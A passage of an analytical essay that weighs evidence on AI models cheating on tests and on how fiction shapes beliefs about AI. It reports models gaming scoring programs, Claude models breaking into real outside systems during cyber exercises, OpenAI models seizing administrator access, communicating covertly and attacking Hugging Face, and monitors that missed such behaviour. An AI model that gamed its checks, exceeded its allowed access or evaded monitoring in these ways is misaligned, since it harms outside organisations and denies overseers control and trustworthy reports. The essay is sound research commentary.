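How often a model cheats depends heavily on the task. METR found that o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs across one large set of tasks, but in every run of one task from another set. In that second set, o3 could see the whole scoring program, which may have made it easier to think of bypassing it.

### Do early tests stop such systems?

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument assumes that early tests will catch bad behaviour and that companies will act on the results. METR caught o3 cheating before its release, and saw similar behaviour in the version OpenAI released. Cheating also turns up in ordinary use. Rogero reports that the research group Transluce examined real coding sessions for lies about success and attempts to weaken supervision, and judged nearly 2% of them severe.

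Good behaviour in one test may not carry over to another setting. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) compared models across 21 games and found that a model's rate of cheating in one setting did not predict its rate in another. A model may also pass a safety test by accident. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), language models seemed to do well on a test of whether they let people interrupt them, but closer inspection showed they had misunderstood the situation.

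Cheating can also make a test useless as a measure of ability. METR (2026) tried to estimate the length of the tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and METR trusted neither figure.

The most serious evidence comes from cybersecurity exercises. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic described four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left them connected. It found that the models pursued their task recklessly and tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real.

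The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's researchers reran the model from various points in the incident, with clearer signs that it was dealing with the real world. It acknowledged possible harm more often, but its behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulation of the incident, it did something severely harmful about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes another case, in which Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of AISI's test in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations.

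These incidents fit Wiener's warning about machines that nobody inspects until they have finished. In the four that Anthropic first described, each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work without a human turn. Anthropic's tests before release had given no indication of misbehaviour this severe. Its new live monitors reliably catch such behaviour, which suggests that Wiener's handle is a practical remedy. But another of its monitors, which read the models' reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it judged from that reasoning that the systems were simulated.

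Narayanan and Kapoor are right that companies learn from failures, as the lower rate in the newer models suggests. But they were too confident that early tests would stop a system that disregards what people want.

### From cheating to extinction

The evidence supports Wiener's central claim that a machine can pursue its goal at the expense of what people wanted. It also supports part of Omohundro's. Rogero describes how OpenAI models exploited one of the company's internal systems for more than two months, first to pass messages to one another and then to gain administrator control. After OpenAI revoked that access, they found another way to communicate, got onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tests. They were apparently trying to cheat on the tests they had been assigned. Access to other systems was useful for getting a better score, so the models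 didn't need to be given a desire for power to seek it.

The four Claude incidents are still far from the case of a paperclip maximizer, a machine that would exterminate humanity to make paperclips and would have no reason to stop. Anthropic found no goal beyond the assigned task and no attempt to evade oversight, and some of the models tried to stop the task. One ended its attack as soon as it identified its target as real, but it continued in most of Anthropic's reruns, so its stopping may have been luck.

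Extinction would also require a machine powerful enough to overcome everyone who tried to stop it. METR described the cheating it saw in 2025 as relatively benign, and in 2026 it still thought that limited capability did more than good behaviour to keep current models from causing a catastrophe. That protection will weaken as models improve. Wiener similarly wrote in 1964 that human impotence had so far shielded people from the full effects of their folly.

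A fall in detected incidents might only mean that models had learned to hide their cheating. METR says it could become *more* concerned if future models showed much less bad behaviour. For now it is reassured that the cheating is fairly open, since this suggests that OpenAI would also notice something worse.

In Wiener's scenario, mass death requires only that governments let a machine decide when to start a nuclear war, whereas in Omohundro's the machine must first seize power. Tests of cheating can show that a machine like Wiener's might pursue the wrong kind of victory, but not whether any government would put it in charge.

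## Does fiction distort what people believe about AI?

Most people encounter dangerous machines in films, novels and newspapers long before they see any test results. Musa Giuliano has good evidence that fiction influences AI researchers and that their work influences fiction.

When Geraci visited the Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, people there brought up science fiction in nearly every conversation, usually without his prompting, but few thought their research had grown directly out of it. Fiction also drew on research, as when Arthur C. Clarke consulted IBM about computers and put Minsky's theories into the novel *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

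His evidence that stories influence the public and policymakers is weaker. A 2008 report for the US Navy on military robots said that films had made the public unusually sensitive to the risks of robots, whether or not the fears were justified. Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz studied 30 years of *New York Times* coverage and found that the link between AI and science fiction grew stronger from the start of the 1990s. Neither source shows that a film changed what anyone believed about AI.

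### Films as precedents

Musa Giuliano's main worry is what Yudkowsky calls generalization from fictional evidence, which means treating events in a story as evidence about the real world. Yudkowsky coined the phrase in a 2003 talk, according to the page *generalization from fictional evidence* on LessWrong, a web forum that hosts much of his writing. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), he explained the idea and complained that when he mentions advanced AI, people ask more than half the time whether he means something like *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*.

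Hardly any of the people who cite *The Terminator* in arguments about AI believe its events happened. But they treat the film as a precedent, citing the nuclear war that followed the building of a very smart AI as they might cite a war in another country. Yudkowsky once made the same mistake. Someone cited a character in a Vernor Vinge novel as a sign that connecting brains to computers would add little intelligence. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that the character had lost most of his hardware, and then remembered that the character was fictional.

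Stories make poor evidence because writers choose events that will hold an audience. Bostrom's example is a film in which humanity suddenly dies out. Nobody makes that film because nobody would enjoy it, although such an ending may be much more probable than one in which human heroes fight off an army of robots. A novelist also has to decide whether an event happens, even if a forecaster would give it a 60% chance.

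Yudkowsky thinks a film distorts people's thinking mostly before any argument begins. He calls the plot of *The Matrix* a "100-bit proposition". Each bit of evidence halves the number of possibilities, so it takes 100 bits to pick out one from about 10<sup>30</sup>. The figure is only illustrative, but it shows that most of the work is in finding a few futures worth discussing, which people skip when they begin by asking whether *The Matrix* will come true.

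Bostrom similarly complains about the tendency to "assimilate any complex new idea to a familiar cliché". Asimov's three laws of robotics, which date from 1942, are such a cliché. Musa Giuliano wonders why people still bring them up as if nobody had thought about machine safety since. He also points out that a steel skeleton with a machine gun looks better on screen than a cloud of tiny machines that copy themselves by eating everything around them, though the cloud could do far more damage.

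### Vivid stories and small probabilities

Adding detail to a story makes it more convincing but less probable. Suppose a film is about a company that builds a superintelligence by 2040, in the middle of a major war, just after its chief engineer has died. If each of these three events has a 50% chance and none affects the others, the chance of all three is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. But the war and the engineer's death make the plot easier to picture, so it can feel more likely than the claim alone that a company will build a superintelligence by 2040.

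Musa Giuliano makes this point but calls the probabilities "disjunctive", the term for events joined by "or", when he means "conjunctive", the term for events joined by "and". The difference matters because alternatives increase the total danger. If there were three paths to disaster, each with an independent 12.5% chance, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.875<sup>3</sup>, or about 33%. Someone who has seen a film about one path may overestimate the chance of that path and still underestimate the total danger. A plot's vividness is therefore a poor reason to worry less about AI in general, even though it is a reason to distrust that plot.

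Serious writers can be vivid too. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, an interview study, one participant said that the "wonderful stories" in books by Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark make superintelligence easy to talk about, but that this doesn't mean it is the greatest risk. The point is fair, but it is one person's opinion and doesn't show that Bostrom's readers misjudge anything.

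A reference to fiction can also make people take a danger less seriously. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post had given a talk on whether self-copying killing machines might exist in space, an idea familiar from Fred Saberhagen's novels. The commenter noticed that some listeners did not take the question very seriously, and suggested that many people treat an entire argument as science fiction once it mentions any.

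### Stories chosen on purpose

Musa Giuliano does not want researchers to give up fiction. Under Yudkowsky's post, the AI safety researcher Kaj Sotala asked whether a writer could mention the novel *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* only as one example of how an AI's moral programming could break down under conditions its designer had not foreseen. Musa Giuliano thinks there is a strong case for allowing this. He compares the harmful kind of story to the ready-made phrases that George Orwell warned about, which come to mind automatically and take the place of the writer's own thinking.

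Yudkowsky also uses fiction deliberately. He has said that Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora* started the thinking behind his "coherent extrapolated volition", a plan for keeping a self-improving AI true to humanity's interests without specifying those interests in advance. His paper on the plan uses two science fiction novellas as examples of results to avoid.

This is consistent with Yudkowsky's warning, although Musa Giuliano presents it as Yudkowsky giving in to temptation. If someone claims that a rule for machines could never go wrong, a coherent story in which it does is a good reply, because the claim was about what is possible. The story is not evidence of how often the rule would fail. As Musa Giuliano concedes, even a carefully chosen example can make the kind of failure it describes seem more likely than it is.

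Musa Giuliano supposes that fiction is fairly unlikely to distort what professional researchers believe about AI, yet his last example is the scare among researchers over Roko's Basilisk, an imagined superintelligence that punishes people for not helping to create it. It could punish even the dead by torturing perfect simulations of them.

Later accounts suggest that the panic was exaggerated. A user called Roko posted the idea on LessWrong in 2010, and Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned the subject for several years, which made it famous. He has since said that he did not think the argument was right, but objected to anyone publishing an idea they believed might harm its readers. Few forum members seem to have accepted the argument. The basilisk is also a weak example of fiction's influence on belief, because it began as an argument about how a superintelligence might reason, not as a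 story.

### Killer robots and credit scores

Isabella Hermann's *Artificial intelligence in fiction* (2021) cites Musa Giuliano's essay for the claim that science fiction distracts people when they read it as a forecast. Both writers think familiar stories draw attention away from other dangers. Musa Giuliano worries about future disasters that may be more likely or worse than the ones in films, while Hermann worries about what governments and companies already do with AI, such as scoring people, watching them and discriminating against them.

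Hermann argues that film-makers give machines human faces and wills of their own because drama needs characters. In *Ex Machina*, a robot called Ava charms a programmer into helping her escape. Hermann thinks the real risk is software that people never see, which manipulates them for somebody else's profit or political gain. Debates about whether robots deserve rights similarly draw attention away from the badly paid workers who label data and screen violent material for AI companies.

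Hermann prefers to read such films as metaphors. HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001*, can stand for organisations that blame human error because they cannot admit their own flaws. Hermann objects more strongly when film-makers use the same devices to teach science. In *Ghost in the Machine*, a documentary about machine consciousness, a child actor plays an AI that tries to trick a researcher into letting it out.

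This is a good account of why films misrepresent the technology. But Hermann also treats machines that act against people's wishes as fiction, and writes that machines "do not have intentions". This view was easier to defend in 2021, when the article's leading example of real AI was a program that played Go. Claude models have since broken into outside companies' systems while pursuing a task, which matters to those companies largely regardless of whether the models had intentions in the human sense.

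Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether attention to distant dangers reduces concern about present ones, which Hermann does not do. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total, two in the United States and one split between the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines, with short opening texts, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. All participants then rated what AI might do.

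In the first experiment, the headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale, and ratings of its capacity to cause immediate harm by 0.18 points. In the third and largest experiment, the headlines again raised concern about catastrophe but did not reliably change concern about immediate harm. Throughout, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harm than a catastrophe.

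One result did suggest that reading about existential risk distracts people from immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests, and it did not recur in the third experiment.

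These experiments are evidence against the idea that one worry simply drives out another in a person's mind. They don't settle Hermann's complaint, because the participants answered immediately after reading news headlines, whereas film audiences absorb the same plots over decades. People can also raise all their ratings at once, but newspapers have limited front-page space and regulators have limited budgets. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise concludes that the result doesn't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulation.

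Even if attention to existential risk and neglect of present harms grew together, the first may not have caused the second. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers the claim that talk of extinction brings hype and investment, which distract from present harms. It suggests the simpler explanation that ChatGPT attracted the investment, and that the rapid development that followed made more people worry about extinction.

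### Crying wolf

Musa Giuliano also fears that false alarms will lead the public to ignore real ones. His example is the 2017 story about Facebook's chatbots, which a *Forbes* headline called a "creepy preview of our potential future".

He gives no evidence that such stories have worn out the public's patience. The headlines in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments raised concern in 2024, seven years after the chatbot story, so people were still responding to warnings.

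Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work in communication and advocacy, argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public pressure. They tested messages on 1,063 people and report that concern rises when a message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. They think warnings of extinction do not have a lasting effect because people avoid the thought of death, underestimate exponential growth and cannot connect extinction with their own lives. If they are right, it would be hard to move people with such warnings even if newspapers had never printed a false alarm.

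People with something to sell can also distort beliefs without any help from fiction, by making a technology sound safer than it is. Computer vendors did this when they called their machines "fast morons", but Wiener was afraid of just such a machine, a powerful one that does exactly what it is told.

### Talking about gods and believing in them

In *Prompts and Prayers* (2026), Chereș, Groza and colleagues cite Musa Giuliano's essay on the religious echoes in talk about AI and look for more of them in 2,051 posts and comments from six Reddit forums. They used a language model to pick out the religious or spiritual claims. Some people described AI as a god or a saviour, and others feared it as the Antichrist. One joked about saying "please" to chatbots so that the machines would spare them after the revolution.

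Chereș and colleagues conclude that people's relationship with AI is "increasingly mythic and religious". But they found the posts by searching for phrases such as "AI god" and "worship AI", so the posts were bound to contain religious language. They also didn't compare over time, so they can't show an increase. Like Musa Giuliano's quotations, their collection can't show how common such talk is or whether it changes what anyone believes.

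Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, give a better idea of how common such language is. Between May 2023 and August 2024 they asked a sample that matched the US population to complete the sentence "AI is like…", and analysed 11,790 answers. About 10% compared it to a tool, 10% to a brain, and 8% to robots, sometimes the Terminator. About 6% drew on magic and myth: 4% mentioned genies, wizards or fortune tellers, 1% gods, and 1% figures from folklore, such as the fairy godmother. People who chose the genie mostly had its powers in mind, and seldom the warning about careless wishes.

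The metaphors people used for AI were correlated with their attitudes toward it. Age, sex, ethnicity, use of AI and the date of the survey together explained 12% of the variation in how much people trusted AI. This rose to 21% when Cheng and colleagues added the metaphors and how human, warm and competent they made AI sound. Calling AI a god was among the best predictors of trust. But people who already trust AI may choose flattering metaphors, so the survey can't show that the metaphors caused the trust.

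Metaphors may change people's opinions. In earlier experiments that Cheng and colleagues cite, people who read about crime described as a virus were more willing to support rehabilitation than people who read about it described as a beast.

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly for AI and found much less effect. Americans read seven or eight pages about language models or recommendation systems, and answered questions about AI before and after. One version of the text said that nobody understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred only to "the mechanisms behind them". For both technologies combined, the evidence favoured little or no effect of the wording on 12 of 13 measures and was unclear on the last. Talk of gods and genies is more colourful than talk of thinking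 and might have a stronger effect, but this experiment gives no reason to expect that.

Another 97 people read articles warning of severe danger from AI. Afterwards they judged AI's effect on society more harshly, and the data were about 147,000 times more likely if their views had changed than if they hadn't. They also had less faith in safety testing, but that result is less certain because the questions about testing differed before and after the reading. It was unclear whether they had become more worried about losing control of AI.

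Hou and colleagues conclude that what a text says about AI may matter more than whether it makes AI sound human. They acknowledge that small effects could build up over years of reading. Neither they nor Hoes and Gilardi showed anyone a film, so their experiments leave the Terminator's influence largely unmeasured.

### Stories in the training data

Stories about AI may also affect AI systems themselves, which Musa Giuliano did not foresee. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four fairly small language models from scratch and varied the text about AI in their training data. Each model then answered questions that offered one acceptable action and one harmful one, such as avoiding shutdown, so guessing would produce harmful choices 50% of the time. The model trained on ordinary web text chose the harmful action 45% of the time, compared with 31% for a model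 whose training text had most discussion of AI filtered out. Adding invented documents about badly behaved AI to the ordinary text raised the rate to 51%, while adding documents about well-behaved AI cut it to 9%. On questions that the invented documents did not cover, the bad examples made no difference, but the good ones still greatly reduced harmful choices. After further training in following instructions and in safety, the model trained on the extra bad examples chose harmful actions *less* often than the one trained on ordinary text. Answering such questions is also very different from working as an AI agent. The invented documents mixed science fiction and film plots with research papers and news, so Tice and colleagues can't tell how much of the effect came from stories. If text about dangerous machines does make models behave worse, the serious warnings that Musa Giuliano wanted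 to amplify could be contributing along with the films.
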